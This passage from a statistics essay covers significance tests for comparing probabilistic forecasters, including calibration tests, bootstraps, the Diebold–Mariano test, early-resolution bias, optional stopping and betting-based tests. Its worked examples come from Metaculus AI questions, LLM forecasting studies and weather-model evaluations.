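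*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the random rearrangements all differ from one another and from the real data. Most programs don't check for this and may draw the same combination of signs twice. The formula then overstates the p-value, by about .001 for a p-value of .05 when there are about a thousand possible results.

A Monte Carlo p-value also has simulation error, with a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/m) for m draws. For p = .168 and 999 draws this is .012, so a second run could easily give .15 or .19. Both are well above .05, so the conclusion here would be the same. But a p-value of .05 has a standard error of .007 with 999 draws, so a second run could move it across the threshold. With 9,999 draws the standard error is .002. Extra draws reduce only the simulation error and add no information about the forecasters, who have still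 answered only ten questions.

### Drawing outcomes from A's probabilities

To test whether A is calibrated, in the strong sense that each of A's probabilities is correct, the analyst holds A's forecasts fixed and draws new outcomes from them. Question 1 resolves yes in 80% of the draws, question 2 in 10%, and so on. Over many draws, A's Brier score averages .185, with a standard deviation of .06.

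A's real score was .145, which is .04 better than average. About 35% of draws give A a score of .145 or lower, and about 29% give a score at least .04 worse than average, so the two-sided p-value is .63. These ten questions provide no evidence that A is miscalibrated.

The average and standard deviation can also be calculated without simulation. Because x is always 0 or 1, the squared gap splits into two parts:

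(x − p)² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)(1 − 2p).

If p is the true probability, the second part has an expected value of zero and a variance of (1 − 2p)²p(1 − p). Adding over the questions gives a z statistic, the number of standard deviations between the real score and its expected value:

z = Σ(x − p)(1 − 2p) / √Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p).

For A this is −.40/.60, or −.67. David Spiegelhalter proposed the test in 1986 and, according to *Predicating Predictivity* (2019), applied it to medical prognoses and clinical trials. The essay illustrates the test's purpose with Las Vegas, where a forecaster who always predicts a dry day will be right about 90% of the time. Subtracting the expected score adjusts for such easy questions, but only to the extent that the forecaster's probabilities reflect how easy they are, because the expected score is calculated from those probabilities.

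A negative z means that the outcomes A favoured happened more often than A's probabilities implied. On average A should have been on the right side of 50% on 7.3 questions, and was on the right side on eight. Overconfidence produces a positive z. (The last formula in calzone's *Spiegelhalter's Z-test*, the documentation of a software package for checking calibration, lacks the square root. Without it, A's z would be −1.11.)

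The normal approximation gives a p-value of .50 for z = −.67, while the simulation gives .63. They differ because A's mean score can take only values .02 apart, and 13% of the draws give exactly .145. A program therefore has to count ties correctly, and rounding errors in decimal arithmetic can make it miss them. The approximation improves with more questions. When calzone ran the z-test on 10,000 simulated sets of 1,000 calibrated forecasts, the test rejected calibration in 4.9% of them.

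The z-test cannot detect some kinds of miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster says 30% half the time and 70% half the time, and the events happen 40% and 80% of the time. Every forecast is ten percentage points too low, but the factor 1 − 2p is +.4 for the 30% forecasts and −.4 for the 70% forecasts, so the errors cancel and z has an expected value of zero however many questions there are. The documentation of MAPIE, another software package, describes forecasts as better calibrated when the statistic is closer to zero, which is not always true. An analyst can use the same simulated outcomes with a different statistic, such as the number of events that happened. A's probabilities imply an average of 4.9 events, and five happened.

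### Drawing outcomes from B's probabilities

An analyst can also suppose that B's probabilities are the true ones. In each simulated data set, the event in question 1 now happens with probability .6, the event in question 2 with probability .3, and so on. The analyst scores both forecasters on the simulated outcomes and records the mean of d.

If B is right, A should lose, and the simulated means average +.035 with a standard deviation of .058. The real mean was −.065, in A's favour, which gives z = −1.73 and a p-value of .083 by the normal approximation. In the simulation, 6% of the means are −.065 or lower, and another 6% are at least as far above +.035, at +.135 or higher. The two-sided p-value is therefore .12.

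The normal approximation could mislead an analyst who had planned a one-sided test for A's advantage, because it gives a p-value of .042 and the simulation gives .06.

B can be any reference forecast, such as a constant 50%, for which the simulated outcomes are fair coin tosses.

### Redrawing the differences

If A and B are equally accurate, d has an expected value of zero, but this hypothesis doesn't provide probabilities for drawing outcomes. The recentred bootstrap shifts the ten observed differences so that they average zero but keep their original spread. The analyst subtracts the observed mean, −.065, from each difference, so −.12 becomes −.055 and +.07 becomes +.135. The analyst then draws ten of the shifted values with replacement, calculates their mean, and repeats.

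The means obtained this way have a standard deviation of .0405. The observed −.065 is 1.60 standard deviations from zero, so the p-value is about .11.

The paired t-test gave .16 for the same hypothesis and data. Part of the difference from the bootstrap p-value is due to the t distribution's heavier tails, which allow for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from ten values. A normal distribution with the t-test's standard error would give .13. The rest is due to the bootstrap in effect dividing by n when estimating the variance, while the t-test divides by n − 1. This lowers the standard error from .0427 to .0405. If d were normally distributed, a recentred bootstrap at the .05 level would reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time with ten questions and 5.6% with 64. With several hundred questions, the excess over 5% is negligible. For a set this small, the t-test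 or the sign-flip test is safer.

| Source of the random data | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Expected | Observed | z | p, normal | p, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | A is calibrated | A's mean score | .185 | .145 | −.67 | .50 | .63 |
| B's probabilities | B's probabilities are true | Mean of d | +.035 | −.065 | −1.73 | .08 | .12 |
| Recentred differences | A and B are equally accurate | Mean of d | 0 | −.065 | −1.60 | .11 | .11 |

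The calibration test gives the highest p-value because it does not involve B, and A's score was close to what A's own probabilities imply. The other two tests use the same observed mean, which is further from +.035 than from 0. The z for equal accuracy is close to the z for B being right only because the bootstrap means have a smaller standard deviation (.041 against .058).

The spread in the first two schemes comes from varying the outcomes of the same ten questions, while the spread in the bootstrap comes from varying which questions are in the set.

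### Metaculus's record on AI questions

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, May 2023) responded to a claim that forecasts by the platform's users on yes-or-no AI questions were near chance. The claim rested on a Brier score of .237, close to the .25 that a constant 50% forecast scores. Metaculus objected that this figure covered only some of the questions. On all 64 that had resolved, the Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of users' forecasts, scored .207. A second aggregate, which gives more weight to users with better records, scored .182.

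Metaculus then ran the same type of simulation, drawing outcomes from the crowd's probabilities instead of A's. It resolved each question "yes" with a probability equal to the average Community Prediction, independently of the others, and scored the forecasts on the simulated outcomes. Although the crowd was perfectly calibrated in this simulation, its score was worse than .207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the test could not reject the hypothesis that the crowd was calibrated. Metaculus argued that nobody could therefore conclude that the crowd was near chance.

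That does not follow, because a forecaster who always says 50% can be calibrated while performing exactly at chance, and failing to reject one hypothesis does not rule out another. The simulation does show that a score of .207 need not reflect poor forecasting, since even a perfectly calibrated crowd would fairly often get a score like that on hard questions.

One way to test whether the crowd beat chance is to keep its forecasts and simulate each of the 64 outcomes with a fair coin toss. Metaculus's summary figures are enough for a rough estimate of the result. Let v be the average squared distance of the forecasts from 50%. A calibrated crowd has an expected score of .25 − v. Nearly a quarter of the scores simulated for a calibrated crowd were worse than the real score of .207, so their average must have been about .19, which makes v about .06. With coin-toss outcomes, the same forecasts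 would score .25 + v on average, or .31, with a standard deviation of √(v/64), or .031. The real score is more than three standard deviations better than that average, which gives a p-value of about .001.

A recentred bootstrap of the differences between the crowd's scores and .25, the score of a constant 50% forecast, would test the stronger claim that the crowd is more accurate than that forecast. The mean difference is −.043. For forecasts about this far from 50%, the differences should have a standard deviation of roughly .2 across questions, so the standard error is about .025 and the p-value is near .1. The crowd's forecasts were very probably related to the outcomes, but with only 64 questions, it is uncertain whether they were more accurate than saying 50% every time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) summarised Metaculus's results as significantly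 better than chance. For the yes-or-no questions, that is clear only if "chance" means that the outcomes were coin tosses.

All of these calculations assume that the 64 outcomes were independent. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier analysis, counted 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would occur by a certain date. A general speed-up in AI research would make many such questions resolve "yes" together. If the forecasts on them lean the same way, their errors are correlated, and the crowd's average score varies more than it would in a simulation with independent outcomes.

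A wider distribution would bring the share of simulated scores worse than .207 closer to a half, so the test would still not reject calibration, but the evidence against chance would weaken. If the 64 questions held only as much information as 32 independent ones, the p-value for coin-toss outcomes would rise from about .001 to about .02, and the one for equal accuracy from about .1 to nearly .25. Simulating correlated outcomes can replace such guesses about the amount of information with an explicit assumption about the correlation.

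The evidence is stronger for the 88 questions with numeric answers. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 and scored the forecasts with the CRPS. The Community Prediction scored .096, while a uniform distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, scored .172. Metaculus redrew the questions with replacement and reported a probability below .1% that the crowd's average would be as poor as the uniform distribution's. The uniform distribution's own score depends on the outcome, from .083 in the middle of the range to .333 at either end, so an analyst should redraw it together with the crowd's score. The gap is probably large enough that doing so would not change the conclusion. But a uniform distribution is a weak reference, because it uses only the limits that the question's author chose.

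Prieto examined a separate Metaculus tournament on AI progress, commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved. About 70% of the final forecasts beat the uniform distribution, and he concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". He also tested calibration by checking whether the true values were spread evenly over the ranges the forecasts implied. He found no departure from calibration when he pooled the questions. When he separated them by category, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors had cancelled out in the pooled test, much as opposite errors do in Spiegelhalter's test.

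### The recentred bootstrap in the AIA Forecaster report

The recentred bootstrap has become a common way to compare AI forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on questions that had not yet resolved, and bootstrapped the differences in overall score under the null hypothesis of no difference. Superforecasters, people with a long record of accurate forecasts, beat the best language model of the time by .096 to .122 (p < .001).

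Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AIA Forecaster* to compare a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs with a rival. They applied the recentred bootstrap, with 10,000 draws, to the question-by-question score differences. In their system, several language-model agents search the news and forecast independently. A supervising agent then reconciles their answers, and a final step moves the combined probability away from 50%.

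| Question set | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | .1076 | Superforecasters, .1110 | .15 |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | .1099 | Superforecasters, .1152 | .09 |
| ForecastBench, market questions from the original set | 76 | .0753 | Superforecasters, .0740 | .43 |
| MarketLiquid, from a prediction market | 1,610 | .1258 | Market price, .1106 | .057 |

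(The superforecasters' score on the original set is .111 here and .096 in Karger and colleagues' paper because the latter gives the 76 market questions the same total weight as the other 422.)

Alur and colleagues describe their system as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A high p-value alone is weak evidence of parity. But the p-value of .15 on the original set implies a standard error of only about .002 to .003, and the corresponding interval limits any superforecaster lead to about .003. That limit is much better evidence that the two were close. On the 76 market questions, the uncertainty is probably several times larger.

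Their appendix does not state whether the p-values are one-sided or two-sided, but they appear to be one-sided. The mean difference on the 76 questions is only .0013, so a two-sided p-value of .43 would require the differences to have a standard deviation of about .014, several times smaller than on either of the larger ForecastBench sets. If the p-values are one-sided, doubling them makes them comparable with two-sided ones, and the p-value for the market's lead on MarketLiquid becomes about .11.

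The bootstrap also holds the system's answers fixed, although a language model can give a different probability each time it runs. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that counting only the uncertainty from the choice of questions "dramatically understates" how much such scores vary. On the original set, the average of ten runs of an intermediate version scored .1140 and a single run scored .1182, a gap larger than the system's lead over the superforecasters. If the system under test is a single run, an analyst with several runs per question can include this variation by drawing a question and then one of its runs.

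All four comparisons in the table use questions whose answers were already known when the system ran. The team estimated that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information, a problem that p-values cannot reveal. They therefore ran a live test in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed in time, the system scored .1002 and the market price scored .1111, but the team stated that 64 markets were too few to distinguish the two statistically. If the per-market score differences had a standard deviation of .1, detecting a true advantage of .011 with 80% power would take about 660 markets.

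Metaculus has larger live comparisons of other systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's results, reports four quarterly contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, on questions whose answers nobody knew. The bots trailed in all four, with p-values of .036, .079, .001 and .00001. A simulation would need at least 99,999 draws to produce the smallest of these. The review expresses doubt about claims that language models have matched superforecasters, though it describes the work of Alur and colleagues as the most careful of them.

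The bootstrap also requires independent differences, and the table's row counts overstate how many of the differences are independent. MarketLiquid's 1,610 forecasts come from 322 markets, each forecast on five dates. All five share one outcome, so an unexpected result worsens all five scores. Drawing the 1,610 differences separately would count that result as five independent surprises and make the p-value too low.

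## Forecasts repeated over time

The standard error of a score depends on the number of independent observations. When many forecasts share an outcome, as in the MarketLiquid set, this number is far smaller than the number of forecasts. The unit that counts as one observation depends on which part of the data repeats.

| What repeats | Example | Independent observation |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | A forecaster revises one probability daily until the question resolves | The question |
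| Model samples | A language model answers one question five times | The question |
| Questions | A forecaster answers the same question every month about a new month | The month, discounted for its correlation with nearby months |

### Updates on one question

The usual score for a changing forecast is the time-weighted Brier score, Σ wₜ(pₜ − x)², where pₜ is the forecast in effect on day t, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights wₜ add up to one. Normally every day has equal weight. Suppose a question stays open for 200 days and the event happens. A forecaster who said 50% for 100 days, 70% for 60 and 90% for 40 scores .5 × .25 + .3 × .09 + .2 × .01, or .154. An unweighted average of the three forecasts' Brier scores would be .117, and the forecaster could lower that figure by submitting many small revisions near the end, when the outcome was almost clear.

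To compare two forecasters, the analyst averages d over the days when both had an active forecast. This gives one value of d per question, which can go into any of the paired tests.

The 200 daily values of d can't be treated as 200 independent observations because they all depend on the same outcome. If A's forecast is above B's every day, A scores better on all 200 days if the event happens and worse on all 200 if it doesn't. A sign test on the days would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ in either case, even though there is only one outcome. Averaging d over more days doesn't reduce the effect of chance on the outcome, because the average still has two possible values, one for each outcome, which differ by twice the average gap between the forecasts.

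Time-weighting can also make the Brier score improper when a question closes early. Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen by a given date, and they resolve as soon as it does. Suppose such a question has a planned length of 100 days, and the event will happen on day 50 or not at all. A forecast made on day 1 then counts for a fiftieth of the average if the event happens and a hundredth if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 33%. The remedy is to divide the summed daily scores by the planned 100 days in both cases and to count zero error for each day after the event.

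### Repeated answers from a language model

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, researchers often sample several per question. If an analyst takes k answers on each of n questions, the variance of the mean difference is

(σ_q² + σ_s²/k) / n,

where σ_q² is the variance between questions and σ_s² the variance between answers to the same question. Extra answers shrink only the second term. If σ_q is .15 and σ_s is .10, going from one answer to five cuts the standard error by 13%, and going from five to a hundred cuts it by only another 4%.

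The bootstrap handles this if the analyst draws whole questions and keeps all the answers to each question together. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, did so in a study of scoring rules as training rewards. They trained five versions of the language model GPT-OSS-120B on resolved news questions, rewarding each version with a different proper score. They then took five answers from each version, and from the untrained model, on 965 new questions. In each of 2,000 draws they resampled the questions, kept all five answers to each, and recalculated the difference in Brier score between a trained version and the untrained model. (The two beta scores in the table are proper scores that give extra weight to errors in a chosen range of probabilities, low ones for Beta(2,8) and those near 50% for Beta(8,8).)

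| Training reward | Difference from untrained model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −.0207 | −.0304 to −.0116 |
| Brier score | −.0213 | −.0314 to −.0118 |
| Spherical score | −.0181 | −.0287 to −.0079 |
| Beta(2,8) | −.0184 | −.0275 to −.0096 |
| Beta(8,8) | −.0130 | −.0258 to −.0013 |

All five intervals exclude zero, though the 99% interval for Beta(8,8) runs from −.0290 to +.0027. The interval for the Brier reward implies a standard error of .0050. If the model had given the same answer all five times, treating the 4,825 answers as independent would have reduced the standard error to .0022 without adding any information.

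When forecasts are scored by squared error, the average score of five answers is worse than the score of their average by exactly the variance of the answers, so averaging the answers first gives a better score whenever they differ. Turtel and colleagues found that taking the median of five answers improved the untrained model's score from .1861 to .1788. An analyst should decide beforehand whether the forecaster under test is a single answer or the median of five.

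The intervals apply only to these particular trained models. Training is random too, so a claim that one reward trains better forecasters than another needs several training runs per reward, with each run counted as one independent observation. In the main comparison, the model trained on the Brier score beat the one trained on the log score by .0005. When the team trained three models with each reward, the scores ranged from .1635 to .1682 for the Brier reward and from .1638 to .1670 for the log reward, and the log reward had the better average.

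### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same question every month, such as whether any new model will set a record on a certain benchmark that month. Each month has its own outcome, but the differences between their scores may be correlated across months, for instance because A handles a period of rapid progress better than B. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for such series in 1995. It replaces the ordinary variance in the paired t-test with one that includes these correlations.

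Let d₁, …, d_T be the differences over T periods. The variance of their mean is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by T². If the series is stable, the covariance depends only on the number of periods between the two values, so write γⱼ for the covariance of values j periods apart. There are T pairs with a gap of zero and, counting both orders, 2(T − j) pairs with a gap of j. The variance of the mean is therefore

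(1/T) [γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/T) γⱼ],

with the sum running over j from 1 to T − 1. In a long series, 1 − j/T is close to one at every gap where the covariance is appreciable, and the bracket approaches the long-run variance, ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …). The test statistic is the mean difference divided by √(ω²/T), which approximately follows a standard normal distribution if A and B are equally accurate.

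In the simplest kind of dependence, each value is correlated with the one before it by ρ, and the correlation at gap j is ρʲ. The long-run variance is then γ₀ multiplied by

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = .5 the factor is 3. With 120 monthly differences, the effective sample size is 40, and the correct standard error is 1.73 times the ordinary one. A difference that appears to be 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = .01) is actually 1.44 (p = .15). Someone who ignored the dependence and tested at the .05 level would reject a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time. The factor rises with the correlation, from 1.5 at ρ = .2 to 9 at ρ = .8.

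### Overlapping horizons and short series

Long horizons also make forecast errors correlated, because the forecast periods overlap. Suppose a forecaster predicts every month whether a benchmark score will exceed some level three months later. An unexpected model release in late March can upset the forecasts made in January, February and early March, because all three were still open. If the forecaster always makes full use of the information available at the time, errors from forecasts made three or more months apart are uncorrelated, because no surprise affects both.

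For a horizon of h periods, Diebold and Mariano therefore summed the estimated covariances γ only up to gap h − 1. This cut-off relies on the forecasts being as good as the available information allows, but the null hypothesis requires only that A and B be equally accurate. If either forecaster repeats the same mistake for a year, the correlations will last longer than the horizon.

The statistic also rejects too often in short series. The economists David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies it by

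√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and compares the result with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With 24 monthly forecasts and a six-month horizon, the multiplier is .77. With a horizon of one period, the corrected statistic is exactly the paired t statistic.

The correction does not solve the main difficulty, which is estimating the long-run variance from a few periods. If we treat the ten invented questions as ten consecutive months with a one-month horizon, the statistic is −1.52 and p = .16, as before. With a two-month horizon, the analyst adds the covariance of neighbouring months. The estimated correlation between neighbours is −.48, so the variance estimate falls from .0164 to .0007, the corrected statistic becomes −6.5 and the p-value falls to .0001. With a three-month horizon, the estimated variance is −.004. A variance cannot be negative, so the test statistic cannot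 be computed. A correlation estimated from ten values has a standard error of about .3, so the −.48 may be mostly noise.

Negative variance estimates are common in small samples. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports simulations with a six-period horizon in which the estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight, but rarely with 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but this makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test automatically rejects equal accuracy.

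Another remedy is to give the covariances declining weights, which prevents a negative variance estimate. The estimate can still be poor. With weights of two thirds and one third on the first two covariances, the uncorrected statistic for the ten questions is −3.1. The test that performed best in the simulations, from *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2015), uses larger critical values to allow for uncertainty in the variance estimate. With ten monthly outcomes, though, no correction can give a reliable estimate of the dependence.

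### Resampling blocks of periods

The block bootstrap accounts for dependence without an explicit formula for it. The analyst draws blocks of consecutive values of d, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original. This preserves the correlations within each block. The means of many such series give a confidence interval, or a p-value if the analyst first recentres the differences on zero. In a variant called the stationary bootstrap, the block length varies randomly around a chosen average.

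Short blocks miss some of the dependence between periods, while long ones leave too few blocks to resample. For the series with ρ = .5, whose variance factor should be 3, blocks of four periods give about 2.1, blocks of eight about 2.5 and blocks of twelve about 2.7. But 120 periods contain only ten separate blocks of twelve, so the estimate becomes erratic. A block should be at least as long as the forecast horizon, and longer if the correlations of d persist. The best length increases roughly with the cube root of T, so a series eight times as long needs blocks about twice as long.

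Researchers who test machine-learning weather models choose the block length differently. *GenCast* (2023) used an automatic rule that estimates the best average length from the data. It applied the rule to the differences between the two models' scores rather than to either model's own scores. The differences are the right series to use because pairing may already have removed much of the correlation. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) compared systems on 102 weekly forecasts in blocks of eight weeks. Its appendix describes the resulting intervals as "optimistic", because the blocks preserve dependence over weeks but the two-year test was too short to show how much results vary from year to year.

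The block length can also come from a natural grouping, such as the year. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026), a study of El Niño forecasts reaching up to 18 months ahead, resampled 36 whole years and kept all the forecasts begun in the same year together. It repeated the analysis with blocks of two, three and four years because El Niño events and the forecasts themselves can run past December. Rerunning a test with longer blocks is an easy check. If the interval widens markedly, the original blocks were too short.

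For very short series, there may be no good method. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) used a stationary block bootstrap for most of its comparisons, some with more than 900 dates, but used a Wilcoxon test for a 26-week contest. The Wilcoxon test treats the weeks as independent, so its p-values will be too low if the weekly differences are positively correlated.

### What long weather records show

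Weather centres can produce hundreds of comparable forecasts a year, so they could measure how much dependence between forecasts matters. Geer's experiments at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) cover two and a half years of twice-daily forecasts. The errors of successive five-day forecasts had a correlation of .76, because some weather patterns stay hard to predict for days. Taking paired differences lowered the correlation to .15 between successive forecasts and .07 between forecasts a day apart.

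Even these small correlations distort a test. The long-run variance formula multiplies the variance by 1 + 2(.15 + .07) = 1.44, so the standard error should be 20% larger than the ordinary one. Geer's model of the dependence gave 22%. He checked this against the two versions of the weather model that differed only in rounding. When he divided their record into eight periods, the uncorrected t-test showed a significant difference at one or more forecast ranges in five of them. With wider error bars, only one period still showed such a difference, which is not surprising because each period involves more than one test.

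With 60 forecasts, a change in the five-day score must exceed 1% to be significant, or about 1.3% after the correction. Most useful changes to the ECMWF model are smaller. A 0.5% change is significant only with at least 424 forecasts, and with 424 the chance of detecting it is about even.

Spacing the forecasts further apart reduces the correlation but makes the test take longer. Geer calculated that testing the 0.5% change would take 212 days with two forecasts a day and 572 days with one every two days. He also advised against estimating the correction from the record being tested. In simulations with 60 forecasts and a true inflation of about 1.22, the estimates ranged from 0.65 to 1.98. He recommended using a fixed value from a much longer record. Such records are available for weather models but rarely for forecasts about AI.

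The size of the correction for dependence varies widely. *GraphCast* (2022) compared a machine-learning model with ECMWF's main forecast on 730 occasions. After the correction, the effective sample size ranged from 16 to 501, depending on the weather variable and how far ahead the forecasts were made. In *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), 244 forecasts were equivalent to between 90 and 215 independent ones. An analyst therefore can't assume that a correction estimated from one set of forecasts will suit another.

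Tests of calibration can also mislead when forecasts overlap in time. In *Assessing the Reliability of Ensemble Forecasting Systems under Serial Dependence*, Bröcker (2018) simulated a slowly changing quantity and issued forecasts that were calibrated by construction. Each forecast was a set of simulated values, and the ordinary test checked whether the outcomes' ranks among those values were evenly distributed. With 100 forecasts made ten steps ahead, this test gave a p-value of .0019, wrongly rejecting calibration. A test that allowed for the overlap gave .72. Over 1,000 repetitions with longer records, the ordinary test's p-values clustered near zero, while the corrected test's were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for calibrated forecasts.

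The same simulation shows that a test can be valid even when outcomes are correlated. Successive values of the quantity had a correlation of .95, but the ordinary test was valid for forecasts one step ahead, because each forecast already accounted for the previous outcome and the remaining errors came only from new, unpredictable changes. Bröcker also tried forecasts of a simulated fluid 20 steps ahead, where the correction only raised the p-value from .27 to .33.

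For the Brier score of a single forecaster, dependence matters more when the forecasts are accurate and the event is rare. When events occur in runs, forecasts that track them also come in runs, which makes neighbouring scores more alike. The Brier skill score is less sensitive to dependence. Lahiri and Yang (2016), in *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, derived variances for both scores that allow for dependence. Applying them to economic forecasts, they found that the conventional variances understated the uncertainty.

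### Models that change every few months

All of these methods for repeated questions need many periods and a stable series, in which the mean of d and its correlations stay the same. Forecasts from a language model that its developer replaces every four months meet neither condition. A weekly question gives about 17 outcomes per version, equivalent to about six independent ones if ρ is .5. By the estimate from the ten-question set, detecting a true advantage of .065 would take about 35 independent questions, which at ρ = .5 means 105 weeks, or six successive versions of the model.

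Pooling the versions gives a longer series but changes the hypothesis being tested. Suppose one version has a mean d of +.05 against a fixed rival for 60 weeks and its successor has a mean of −.05 for the next 60. The overall mean is zero, so the test will usually not detect a difference, although the first version was worse than the rival and the second was better. The change in mean can also be mistaken for dependence between weeks. If d has a standard deviation of .135 within each version and the weeks are independent, the pooled series will have a correlation of about .12 at every short gap. Including eight such covariances more than doubles the estimated variance. The pooled mean is meaningful only as the record of someone who always uses the latest version, and that record may not predict how the next version will do.

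The evaluation of GraphCast over Brazil suggests a partial solution. It used four separate months, treated them as independent, and estimated the correlation within months from all four. An analyst could do the same with model versions, pooling their data to estimate the dependence within versions but testing each version's mean difference separately. This requires the dependence to be similar across versions, and each mean difference would still be estimated from only a few outcomes.

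Weather centres can test a model without waiting for new outcomes by freezing it and running it on years of past weather, as ECMWF did to get its 1,885 forecasts. A new language model's training data may already contain the answers to old questions. Researchers can safely test a frozen model on questions that arise after its training ends, but its developer may have replaced it by the time it has a long record. To test a current model within a few months, researchers usually have to ask many different questions at once and then allow for correlation between questions instead of between periods.

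## Testing before every question has resolved

Questions about AI can stay open for months or years, and analysts often want to draw conclusions before all of them resolve. Testing early can mislead analysts in two ways, and a method that prevents one error does not prevent the other. First, the questions that resolve earliest are not a fair sample of the whole set. Second, a p-value that is checked repeatedly will sometimes fall below .05 by chance.

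### Early resolutions favour whoever expected the event

A question such as "Will X happen before 2034?" can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve No only at the deadline, so every such question that resolves early resolves Yes.

In a post about its 2024 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus uses 100 imaginary questions to show how early scoring can favor the worse forecaster. Each question lasts ten years and has a 20% chance of resolving Yes, spread evenly over the decade. It can resolve No only at the end. One forecaster correctly says 20% on every question and another says 50%. After a year, about two questions have resolved, both Yes, giving the correct forecaster a Brier score of .64 and the other .25. The ranking stays wrong until the end of the tenth year, when about 80 questions resolve No together. The expected scores then become .2 × .64 + .8 × .04 = .16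 for the correct forecaster and .25 for the other.

Significance tests make the problem worse, because the wrong answer becomes more statistically significant as early resolutions accumulate. After three years, about six questions have resolved, and the 50% forecaster has won each by .39. The exact sign-flip test gives p = 2/64, or .03. After five years and ten resolutions, p is .002.

Whether early results are biased toward Yes or No depends on the question's wording. "Will a system achieve this by 2034?" can resolve early only as Yes, while "Will the record still stand in 2034?" can resolve early only as No. In both cases, forecasters who expected change score better on the early results. Questions about AI capabilities usually ask whether a system will achieve something by a given date, so early results tend to make people who expect fast progress look more accurate than they are.

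Metaculus's remedy is to count a question only after its scheduled resolution date, even if everyone has known the outcome for years. This works because the question's author set the date before anyone knew the outcome. The drawback is having to wait for scores. The wait was short in the bot tournament, where every question was due to resolve within about three months, but the ten-year questions would produce no scores for a decade, and some questions about AI risks stay open even longer.

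Forecasters can shorten the wait by also giving probabilities for earlier dates. After one year, all 100 questions can be scored on whether the event happened in that year, including the questions that are still open. If the two forecasters spread their probabilities evenly over the decade, they give 2% and 5% for the first year, and the correct forecaster again has the better expected score, but by only .0009. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 680 questions by the sample-size formula given earlier, compared with 56 at the ten-year deadline.

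### Stopping when the p-value looks good

Suppose the ten invented questions resolve in the order of the table, and an analyst runs the paired t-test after each one. After question 3, A has won all three by similar amounts, and the p-value is .035. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that A is the better forecaster. B then wins question 4, which raises the p-value to .24. After all ten questions, the p-value is .16.

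The .05 threshold limits false alarms for one test at a sample size chosen in advance, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With the sign test, an analyst who tests only once, after ten questions, rejects equal accuracy if either forecaster has won at least nine, which happens 2.1% of the time when the forecasters are evenly matched. An analyst who checks after every question also rejects if one forecaster wins the first six, or eight of the first nine, and the false alarm rate rises to 5.5%.

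Henzi and Ziegel measured how repeated checking affects the t-test by simulating 600 pairs of equally accurate forecasts. Checking after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts as well as at the end raised the false alarm rate of a one-sided test from 5% to 12%. The rate depends on the number of checks but hardly on the number of forecasts. With ten evenly spaced checks of a two-sided test, it is about 19%. Someone who keeps collecting data and checking forever is certain to reject a true null hypothesis.

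Henzi and Ziegel point out that the same thing can happen with existing data, because researchers often try a method on a small part of a data set and go on to the rest only if the first results are promising.

An analyst who plans the checks in advance can keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each one. With four evenly spaced checks, the threshold is a p-value of about .018. This suits clinical trials, whose organizers control when data arrive, but a test that allows any number of checks at any time is more useful for AI forecasts because nobody controls when the questions resolve.

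### Testing by betting

Such a test can take the form of a bet against the null hypothesis. The analyst starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and, after each question, multiplies it by

1 − .5d.

The capital grows when A wins and shrinks when B wins. On the ten questions, it reaches 1.19 after question 3, peaks at 1.43 after question 9 and ends at 1.35.

Under the null hypothesis, A is no better than B on any question, so the expected value of d, given everything known when A and B made their forecasts, is at least zero. The expected factor is then at most 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. Because d lies between −1 and 1, each factor lies between .5 and 1.5, and the capital never becomes negative.

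Under these conditions, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It holds because a bettor who plans to stop on reaching 20 still has an expected final capital of at most 1. If the bettor reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected capital, and the other cases could not offset them because the capital is never negative.

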